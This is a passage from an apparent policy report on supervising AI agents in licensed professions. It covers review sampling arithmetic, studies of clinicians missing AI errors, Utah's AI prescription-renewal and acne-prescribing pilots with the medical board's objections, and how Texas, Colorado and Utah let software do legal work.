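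The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which issues opinions but cannot take away a license, considered a related case (Case 24-02). An engineer used AI drafting software and reviewed the resulting plans only at a high level, missing errors that included omitted safety features. The board accepted the use of the software but found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge.

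In accounting, the partner in charge of a public company's audit must supervise the team, and must do so more closely when the risk is higher or the team is less able. That principle doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI agent does the work. The Treasury's rules for tax practitioners are harder to apply to agents. They presume that a practitioner was diligent in relying on another person's work if she took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating "the person." A firm may not be able to claim this presumption for software, even if it tests the agent thoroughly.

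The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires each firm to supervise the people who work for it (Rule 3110) and to test its system of supervision (Rule 3120). FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) treats AI agents as a new concern. The risks it lists include agents acting without human sign-off, exceeding their authority and being hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. The law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* that once an AI system takes actions, a brokerage must apply both rules to it and keep records of what it does.

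For generative AI in general, FINRA describes logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having humans check regularly for errors (Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025)). RegTech Analyst's *GenAI governance tops FINRA’s 2026 agenda* includes structured sampling by experts among these checks. This approach fits agents better than a rule about assistants does, because it makes the firm responsible for a system of controls.

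### Three ways to check

A licensee can review every case before it takes effect, review every case afterward, or check only a sample. Suppose an agent handles 3,200 routine cases a day, one in a thousand contains an error, and a licensee needs three minutes to check each case. One licensee can then check 160 cases in an eight-hour day.

| Arrangement | Reviewers needed | What happens to the day's errors (about three) |
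|---|---|---|
| Every case, before it takes effect | 20 | A reviewer sees each one in time to stop it |
| Every case, afterward | 20 | A reviewer sees each one after the agent has acted |
| A random 5% sample, afterward | 1 | There is an 85% chance that the reviewer sees none of them |

The last figure follows from the sample size. If one case in 1,000 contains an error, the chance that 160 randomly chosen cases include at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰, or about 15%.

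Reviewing every action afterward takes as much work as reviewing it beforehand. It only removes the wait, so it makes sense where someone can undo the action. A lawyer can correct a misleading intake chat the same afternoon, but by the time someone reviews a prescription, the patient may already have taken the wrong tablet. Utah designed its prescription pilot to start with review beforehand, then move to review afterward, and finally to reviewing only a sample.

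Sampling saves nearly all the labor, but it is a poor way to find individual mistakes and a slow way to measure the agent's overall quality. If a day's sample contains no errors, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.9%, or about 60 errors a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take one reviewer about 19 days, checking about 3,000 cases without finding an error. Sampling is better at catching a sudden failure. If a software update raised the error rate to 5%, a day's sample would contain about eight errors and would almost certainly expose the problem, although the agent would by then have made about 160 mistakes.

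An error rate of 0.1% may also be optimistic. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical agents that rarely invented facts when tested alone but did so at rates approaching 14% when connected in a pipeline, because later agents built on earlier mistakes.

A reviewer can do better by choosing which cases to check. LaRocco and colleagues want a prescribing agent to stop and call a clinician whenever its confidence is low. This works only if the agent's confidence matches its accuracy, and language models tend to be overconfident. The best evidence for directing human attention this way comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or AI-supported screening, in which AI scored the risk and most low-risk scans went to only one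 radiologist. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. But at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not support leaving cases unread.

#### Regulators already accept sampling for people

Defenders of sampling can point out that supervisors of human assistants rarely check everything. Tennessee's rules have required physicians to review at least 20% of a nurse practitioner's charts every 30 days, and FINRA lets firms use risk-based review for much of their correspondence. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than a nurse whose charts a doctor only samples, it would be odd to require the doctor to read every prescription renewal by the agent.

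This is a good argument, but a doctor supervising an agent would leave far more charts unread, and nurse practitioners have their own licenses to lose. In Texas, a physician can generally delegate prescribing to at most the equivalent of seven full-time nurse practitioners or physician assistants. If each saw 20 patients a day, a doctor checking at Tennessee's rate would read 28 charts and leave 112 unread, compared with 3,040 unread for the agent above.

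On the other hand, a company can test an agent on thousands of old cases before it treats anyone, which isn't possible with a nurse. Copies of the agent also behave in much the same way, so checking a sample of their work gives evidence about all of them, though they also share any flaw. Checking only a sample therefore seems reasonable for low-risk, reversible work once the agent has passed thorough testing. It is much harder to justify for new prescriptions or court filings, where a single missed error may do serious harm.

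### Do professionals catch the errors?

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a reviewer who sees an error recognizes it. Experiments suggest that this often isn't true.

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, tested something close to sign-off. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which the physicians could edit before sending. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

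Professionals trained to use AI may still be misled by its mistakes. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted mistakes into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received sound advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

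Both studies were small and used simulated patients. People might be more careful when they know a real patient will take the drug. The physicians in Pakistan were also making diagnoses with AI advice rather than approving an agent's finished work.

But the experiments were easier than real supervision in one respect, because errors were common. They appeared in four of 18 drafts in one study and in half the affected group's cases in the other. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer of an agent with a 0.1% error rate would approve about a thousand cases for every one she should stop, and she would get even less practice at noticing mistakes as the agent improved.

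If reviewers catch one error in three, as the primary care physicians did, even 20 people checking all 3,200 cases would stop only about one of the day's three errors. The chance that a single reviewer checking a 5% sample catches any error would drop from 15% to about 5%. The catch rate may differ for other tasks, but a regulator who requires human review should at least measure it. A company could do this by planting known errors among the cases its reviewers see, as the researchers did.

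### Signing without checking

If one doctor had to approve all 3,200 cases in an eight-hour day, she would have nine seconds for each. At that speed she would hardly be reviewing anything and would be lending her license to the agent. The company is tempted to accept this because real review would take 20 doctors, and so is the doctor, because nearly every case she approves will turn out fine.

Professionals let others work under their licenses long before AI agents existed, and some lost their licenses for it. In 1981, two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. Missouri's licensing board revoked the licenses of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. Gillum argued that custom allowed engineers to leave the design of steel connections to the fabricator. A state appeals court upheld the discipline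 in 1988 because Missouri law made an engineer personally responsible for work under his seal.

Other regulators have punished firms for approving larger volumes of work with only nominal review. In 2014 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia debt-collection law firm, alleging that it ran a lawsuit mill. One of its lawyers had signed more than 130,000 suits in two years, or about 260 each working day, which left him less than two minutes for each. The firm later agreed to pay $3.1 million. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner from practicing before it, and fined them $14 million in total. The commission found that the firm had copied old audit papers, changed the dates and passed them off as new work, in a fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings.

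Doctors have also signed off on a computer's decisions in bulk. ProPublica reported in 2023 that software at the health insurer Cigna flagged claims for rejection and company doctors then denied them in batches. The doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up routine payment decisions.

Courts have started to apply the same principle to AI. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama found citations invented by ChatGPT in two motions. She reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case. Only one had used ChatGPT, but the other two had put their names on the motions without checking the citations.

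Many clinicians don't want to give up sign-off. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians, recruited through email lists. Support for letting AI prescribe without a clinician's sign-off was 5% or less for new prescriptions of any kind. For refills of low-risk drugs, support was 23.5% if the patient had no complex conditions and 14% if the patient did. These clinicians may not represent the profession, and they have an interest in keeping the work. But the researchers warn that a nominal sign-off would leave clinicians liable for decisions they had no real chance to oversee.

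Lovén suggests making some license holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign, so they would pay for errors even if they had been careful. This would discourage people from lending out their licenses cheaply, although a company could still find a willing signer with few assets. He also proposes certifying the whole workflow through audits. These would be easier with agents than with paper because the software can record how long each case was open before the licensee approved it. A board that requested those records could spot nine-second approvals without waiting for a patient to be hurt.

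## What happened when Utah let AI renew and write prescriptions?

Utah has let an AI agent do most of the work of renewing a prescription, but a human still makes the final decision. The state's agreement with Doctronic, which offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors, allows for a later stage in which no doctor checks renewals beforehand. By early November 2026, ten months after the launch, the pilot had not reached that stage, so it had produced some evidence about an agent working with a doctor but almost none about an agent working alone.

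### How Utah suspends a rule

In 2024 the Utah legislature passed SB 149, which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's commerce department. The office can relax or set aside a specific state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months. It may then grant up to two one-year extensions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign, and in health care that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

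Companies in any industry can apply, although the state supreme court has run a separate sandbox for legal services. Before its agreement with Doctronic, the office made agreements with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and with Dentacor, for technology that helps diagnose certain dental conditions (JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*).

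The parties signed the Doctronic agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it on January 6, 2026. The published text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is signed despite the word "draft" in its title. Under the agreement, the licensing division relaxes some telehealth rules and will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice.

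The division also promises not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Without that promise, a doctor whose name appeared on thousands of renewals she had never read would risk her license. In its public answers, the office describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched," which is hard to reconcile with this promise.

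The company must still follow other laws, including federal law and privacy rules, and patients can still sue. It also sends the state a monthly report. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

### A renewal, step by step

The patient opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside service. The chatbot must tell her it is AI before it discusses her prescription. She uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers. It then looks her up in Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription histories. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

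The chatbot then interviews her. It confirms how and why she takes the drug, and asks whether it is working and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any lab tests she should have had. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

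The patient can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic doctor if something looks wrong. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician, in person or by video.

Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* (2026). A video visit with one of its doctors cost $39.

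The original list had 192 entries, from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics.

#### Moving from one phase to the next

Under the signed agreement, doctors would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after it reached the pharmacy. From then on, they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

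The state has since tightened the first phase. Each group of medicines now has to reach 250 filled prescriptions and get the AI office's approval before it can move to the second phase. This makes sense, because good results with allergy tablets are weak evidence that the AI will handle blood thinners well. If the groups match the nine drug classes on Doctronic's list, they would need at least 2,250 prescriptions in total.

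250 renewals is a small sample for a safety test. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the state could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.2% were dangerous. If the next 1,000 were also safe, that limit would fall to about 0.24%. The agreement required the company to measure things such as how often doctors agreed with the AI, but it set no minimum scores.

### The results so far

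In May 2026 the state published data from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Overall, at least one doctor approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

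The sample was small, but the percentages are easier to follow when scaled up to 1,000 requests:

| What happened | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved without more information | 22 |
| AI sent the case to a doctor, who agreed with that | 193 |
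| AI sent the case to a doctor, who thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that neither doctor would approve are the ones to worry about in the third phase, when most renewals would go out without a doctor reading them. They aren't necessarily mistakes, since the missing lab result might have been normal, but the AI would have renewed the drug without it.

The method behind the 97% figure also favored the AI. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had held back, so this extra check could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also have given the second doctor some renewals that the first had approved. Both doctors judged the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. They also worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent evaluation.

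But doctors often disagree about routine cases, so 91% agreement may be as high as anyone should expect. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now sends to doctors. The AI office, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. If Doctronic loosens the system, the 91% figure will no longer be a reliable guide, because the AI will be renewing cases it used to send to doctors.

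#### Safety and benefits

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. The company rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as no worse than "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. These results are reassuring about the pilot as it runs now, but they provide little evidence about how safe the AI would be alone, because a doctor could stop a bad renewal before it reached a patient.

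Outside security testers also found weaknesses in the system that someone could deliberately exploit. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard stops prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances.

The office had no solid evidence of benefits at that point, though users and pharmacists liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages. Doctronic claims that failure to take medicines as prescribed leads to 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription. But his examples include patients who can't afford the drug, and a cheaper renewal won't help them much.

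#### What Doctronic had shown beforehand

The company's main evidence before the launch was a study in which its own scientists compared the AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Utah officials said the comparison helped inform their decision, according to Medical Economics (2026).

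The patients in that study had new complaints, whereas the pilot covers people who already have a diagnosis and a prescription, so the study didn't test whether the AI notices when a drug has stopped being suitable. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, said in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* in The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The state could probably have got that data cheaply by running the AI on old renewal requests and comparing its answers with doctors' decisions.

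### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill is a clinical decision because a doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works, and whether a new condition or medicine has made the drug dangerous. Otherwise, a patient can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The members also objected that the state had let "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to have medical professionals review such proposals.

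The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that the legislature had told them to run such tests, that several medical professionals had vetted this one, and that the state had no financial stake in it. They considered the pilot already safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is only to advise the division, and said in a footnote that the board should conduct such business in public meetings.

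The officials' reply to the demand for immediate suspension was reasonable. The doctor's review in the first phase is at least as close as the quick look many renewals get in a busy clinic. But the board was mainly worried about renewals without that review, which are the purpose of the pilot. For those, the officials could only promise that the AI would first have to perform well enough, under an agreement that did not define how well that was.

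Other groups took the board's side. The American College of Physicians urged it to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, rejected the idea that renewal is low-risk administrative work. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, however, attributed most of the resistance to medical AI to health workers' economic fears. Board members do have an economic interest, but several of their objections were specific enough to check, and the AI office acted on some of them within weeks.

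### Health records and blood thinners

The most important objection was that the AI doesn't see the patient's medical record. Surescripts can show that she picked up her tablets in March. It doesn't reliably show that her kidneys have deteriorated since, or that another doctor wanted to lower the dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, sets out three ways to deal with this:

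- Doctronic could renew a drug only if it retrieved the patient's record or she agreed to a free video visit.
- Doctronic would recommend one of those steps on the first or second visit, and record the reason if she declined.
- Nothing would change.

The office recommended the second option because a strict rule could shut out the people the pilot might help most. It estimated that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also pointed out that ordinary care often doesn't meet the strict rule's standard. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without consulting the prescriber.

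The office acknowledged the limits of this comparison. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. The missing record also matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

Two of the office's other arguments are weaker. One is that records would add little safety because a doctor already reviews every renewal, which stops being true beforehand in the second phase and altogether in the third. The other is that the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine lab monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes that patients on several listed drugs have lab results on file. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for example, it calls for:

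- questions about bleeding, recent procedures and other drugs before each refill, with any worrying answer going to a doctor
- a first refill of only 30 days
- a doctor's visit at about 90 days, including a kidney test, and reviews twice a year after that
- current lab results before the drug is released

These precautions are sensible, but they make the agent much less autonomous. A patient who needs a blood test and regular visits to a doctor has less reason to use a chatbot for refills in between.

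The state later removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list. The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company disclaimed all liability for malpractice. The office now forbids companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

Relations with the board have improved since. The AI office and the board set up a working group that now discusses proposals before approval, and the state has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

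### First-time prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, the state announced three more pilots, each of which could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Nolla Health's pilot is the biggest legal step because its AI can write a patient's first prescription for a drug.

Nolla treats mild and moderate acne in adults for $4.99 a month. Patients verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription (ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026)). The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, such as tretinoin or azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

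Nolla's pilot also has three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before it goes out. For up to 500 more patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. In the last stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

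Unlike Doctronic's original agreement, Nolla's plan has a pass mark. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If a patient suffers serious harm, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full review. Doctronic would have missed the 95% target if only agreement with the first doctors counted (91%), but met it if agreement with either doctor counted (97%), so the target means little until the state specifies how to count a disagreement.

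Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. But a trial on 100 people could easily miss a serious problem that affects one patient in 200. That risk may be acceptable for a skin cream, since most mistakes would cause irritation or leave the acne untreated. In that respect, Nolla's first-time prescriptions look safer than Doctronic's renewals of blood thinners, although the law treats a new prescription as the bigger step.

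The other pilots are closer to what Utah had already tried:

| Company | What its AI may do |
|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renew existing prescriptions |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions through a health companion app |
| Expect Fitness | Assess adult women and design pelvic floor exercise and care plans |

August AI and Expect Fitness had not started by October 8. Two of the state's largest health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have agreed to join Utah's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state is also bringing in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). They will review new proposals before approval, which partly addresses Bressman's complaint.

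### The federal question

Utah can waive only its own law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that pilots like Nolla's raise two federal questions: whether the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and whether federal drug law allows an AI to prescribe at all.

Congress exempted some clinical software from device regulation in 2016. To qualify, software must support a health professional, let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and not analyze medical images. In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance on how it applies this exemption. LaRocco and colleagues read the guidance as covering autonomous agents.

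Doctronic can argue that the exemption applies as long as a doctor reviews each renewal, although its chatbot deals directly with patients. In the second phase, renewals would reach the pharmacy before a doctor reviewed them, so the exemption would probably no longer apply. Nolla's case for the exemption looks weaker from the start because its app analyzes scans of the patient's face.

Doctronic's executives consider their AI's work to be the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said. The AI office says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority and that it coordinates with federal agencies.

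The second question arises because federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to give the drug. Utah puts a licensed doctor's name on every prescription, and the doctor approves it either directly or by setting the protocol that the AI follows. Standing orders, which let a nurse give a flu shot without a doctor seeing the patient, are a precedent. But the nurse has a license and can use her own judgment. It is unclear whether a protocol carried out by software counts as the doctor's prescription. H.R. 238, the bill in Congress on AI prescribers, would settle this.

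So far the FDA has not intervened. A spokesperson said in July 2026 that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, but was "committed to encouraging medical innovation." The Associated Press described its approach as hands-off, at least under the current administration. Companies can operate for now, but the FDA could later decide that their software had needed its permission all along.

Other states are offering similar waivers. Arizona had a sandbox for AI by January 2026 and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Texas lets approved companies test AI systems for up to three years without a license or permit that state law would normally require. By July, the Associated Press counted Texas and Wyoming among the states waiving rules for AI. The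 law firm Hooper Lundy expects that the dispute between Utah's AI office and its medical board may recur in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which also haven't settled who oversees an AI that treats patients.

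## How have legal regulators made room for software?

In 1999, a federal court in Texas ruled that a computer program had practiced law, and the state legislature overrode the ruling within months. Regulators in the United States and England have since let software do legal work in four ways: excluding the software from the definition of legal practice, promising not to prosecute the company behind it, admitting the company to a regulatory sandbox, or authorizing a firm that uses the software.

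| Method | What the provider must do | What protection it gets | What a harmed client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by disclaimer (Texas) | State clearly that the product does not replace a lawyer | Selling it is not the practice of law | Ordinary civil claims |
| Non-prosecution policy (Colorado) | Involve a lawyer, inform users, avoid some kinds of cases | The regulator will generally not bring a case | Civil claims and a complaint to the regulator |
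| Sandbox (Utah) | Apply, pass vetting, report data | Permission while it is in the program | Civil claims and a complaint to the sandbox office |
| Authorized firm (Arizona, England) | Get the firm approved and name accountable lawyers | The same right to practice as a law firm | The rights of a law firm's client |

### Exclusion by disclaimer

The program in the Texas case was Quicken Family Lawyer, which Parsons Technology sold with more than 100 legal forms, including wills, leases and premarital agreements. Users answered questions about themselves, and the program suggested documents and adapted them to the answers. Parsons warned users that it could not tell which form was right for them. A state committee that polices unlicensed practice sued, and in January 1999 the judge barred the program's sale in Texas. He called it a "cyber-lawyer" that went well beyond a book of forms, and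 worried that tailored documents look reliable and so are more likely to mislead people.

The legislature then changed the definition of legal practice so that making or selling legal software no longer counts if the product "clearly and conspicuously" states that it is not a substitute for an attorney's advice. Parsons had lost in January despite its warning, but an appeals court lifted the ban that June.

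Texas doesn't require registration, testing or a lawyer for legal software. A harmed customer can still sue for negligence or deceptive advertising, but the statute doesn't stop a company from limiting its liability in its terms of sale. North Carolina requires a licensed lawyer to review the documents that an interactive program generates, although the lawyer doesn't have to stay involved, as Bednarz, Byram and colleagues explain in *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (2026). The state also bars the company from disclaiming liability.

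The Texas wording fits a product better than an agent. It plainly covers a program that drafts a letter to a landlord. If an agent also sent the letter and negotiated with the landlord, a court might decide that this went beyond selling software.

#### Utah's draft rule

Utah may adopt a similar exclusion. Its current rule defines legal practice as advising people or drafting documents for them by applying the law to their circumstances, which chatbots do every day. In August 2026, a working group drafted an exception for technology-based tools, including AI, as new paragraph (d)(14) of Rule 4-802. The draft appears in the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026). A provider would have to tell users that:

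- the tool is not an attorney and does not provide the same advice or service as one
- what they type is not confidential or covered by attorney-client privilege, and others could use it against them in litigation
- the tool can make mistakes and does not replace advice from a licensed lawyer

The exception would not cover anyone who claims to be a lawyer. It would also leave users' other civil remedies intact.

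The privilege warning is useful because courts disagree about whether an opponent may see a litigant's chats with an AI. A federal judge in New York held that conversations with Claude were not privileged because Claude is not an attorney. A federal judge in Michigan treated a litigant's use of ChatGPT as part of her own thinking, so the other side could not demand to see it.

The other notices may help users less. The first says the tool doesn't provide a lawyer's service, but the exception exists to let the tool apply the law to a user's own facts. Users can also easily ignore a recommendation to see a lawyer. Graciela Dela Torre, whose filings led to the Nippon Life suit, already had a lawyer and fired her after consulting ChatGPT.

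The draft leaves open whether Utah should also require a lawyer's involvement. According to the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), the supreme court seemed open to disclaimers when the committee presented its interim findings. Utah had apparently not adopted the exception by early November. A list of proposed rules from Utah Courts (2026) included an amendment to Rule 4-802, open for comment until December 7, but that amendment concerns the debt cases that licensed paralegals may handle.

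### Colorado's promise not to prosecute

Colorado's rules leave less room for OpenAI's argument in Illinois that a chatbot is not a "person." They define unlicensed practice to include owning or controlling a website, app or bot that interactively provides services involving legal judgment. A Colorado committee first considered an exclusion like the one in Texas, but had trouble reconciling it with consumer protection. In September 2025, the state's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel instead published a non-prosecution policy, the first of its kind in the country according to IAALS's *Colorado's New Non-Prosecution Policy Seeks to Balance Innovation, Access, and Consumer Safety*. (IAALS is a legal reform institute at the University of Denver.)

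The office will generally not bring a case against a provider that meets these conditions:

- A licensed lawyer supervises the work, or acts as compliance officer and enforces quality standards.
- The provider says clearly that it is not a lawyer or law firm, and explains who can see users' information.
- Users acknowledge that they are not getting a lawyer's advice, and agree to the privacy terms.
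- The provider refunds fees for work it did not do.
- It takes reasonable steps to prevent errors such as invented cases, and warns users about them.

The policy does not cover a provider that promises a particular result, claims to be as good as a lawyer, or knowingly lets users abuse the legal system. It also excludes cases that could lead to imprisonment or juvenile detention, affect a child's safety, or end someone's custody or parental rights, but it allows help with evictions.

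To keep the policy's protection, a provider may not present itself to anyone else as representing the user. Its software can therefore draft a tenant's letter, but the provider could lose that protection if an agent emailed the landlord on the tenant's behalf.

General chatbots probably don't qualify either, since they answer questions about criminal charges as well as security deposits. Bednarz and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a policy can favor specialized legal tools backed by lawyers over general AI. But nobody in Colorado seems to be prosecuting the companies that offer general chatbots. In September 2026, the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Understanding Unauthorized Practice of Law ("UPL") Issues* told consumers that companies offering AI legal help "could be engaged in" unlicensed practice, and that the office considers harm when deciding whether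 to act. The policy may therefore mostly affect cautious companies.

#### How much the promise is worth

A company gets much weaker protection in Colorado than in Texas. Colorado's policy states that it doesn't create a safe harbor, although Utah's working group describes it as one. The policy doesn't change the law, the office can revise it at any time, and the pilot can last at most three years. A company also can't use the policy as a defense if a private party sues, so clients keep all the claims they had before.

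In September 2026, IAALS and Duke University's Center on Law & Tech published a toolkit for other states. Bednarz and colleagues based it on two years of discussions with more than 250 people. They recommend policies like Colorado's because they are quick and cheap to introduce and cover every qualifying provider without an application. A more cautious regulator could issue a no-action letter, which covers a single product based on the facts its maker has submitted.

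The toolkit acknowledges three disadvantages. Some companies will stay away because the promise is too weak to justify the investment. Most states treat unlicensed practice as a crime as well as a civil violation, so criminal prosecutors would have to agree too. Colorado avoided this complication because it enforces its rules only in civil proceedings. If every state writes its own conditions, a national provider could face 50 policies on top of 50 sets of rules. The toolkit therefore proposes a common core of disclosures, consent and limits on higher-risk work.

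The regulator also learns little from such a policy, because providers don't have to report how their users fare. Colorado promised an evaluation, but its regulator will have to rely mainly on complaints, outside research and data that companies volunteer. As of May 2026, Colorado appeared to be the only state with a public policy of this kind.

### Utah's legal sandbox

Utah's supreme court had already proposed a more ambitious approach in April 2020. It would authorize new kinds of legal providers, monitor them and handle complaints about them, while the state bar continued to regulate traditional firms (LawSites' *Utah proposes sweeping regulatory reforms will fast track pandemic related services* (2020)). The program, a regulatory sandbox, opened that August. Companies could apply to use nonlawyers or software for legal work, and nonlawyers could invest in them. Participants had to tell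 the public about the arrangement. For example, the contract-review company Superlegal displays a notice that it is part of a pilot "allowing the practice of law through technology-based services."

The working group's draft report of August 2026 found that the sandbox had produced no service with little or no lawyer involvement. The court authorized one such company, but it withdrew without launching. Three companies that used software with some lawyer involvement did join: Superlegal; 1Law, which handled personal injury and other matters; and Rasa Legal, which helps people clear criminal records and has since left the sandbox.

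One explanation is timing. When the sandbox opened, legal software mostly filled in forms and routed documents. According to the working group, AI could barely handle complex legal tasks until 2025. By then, anyone could use AI directly, and the companies offering it had not asked Utah or any other state for permission.

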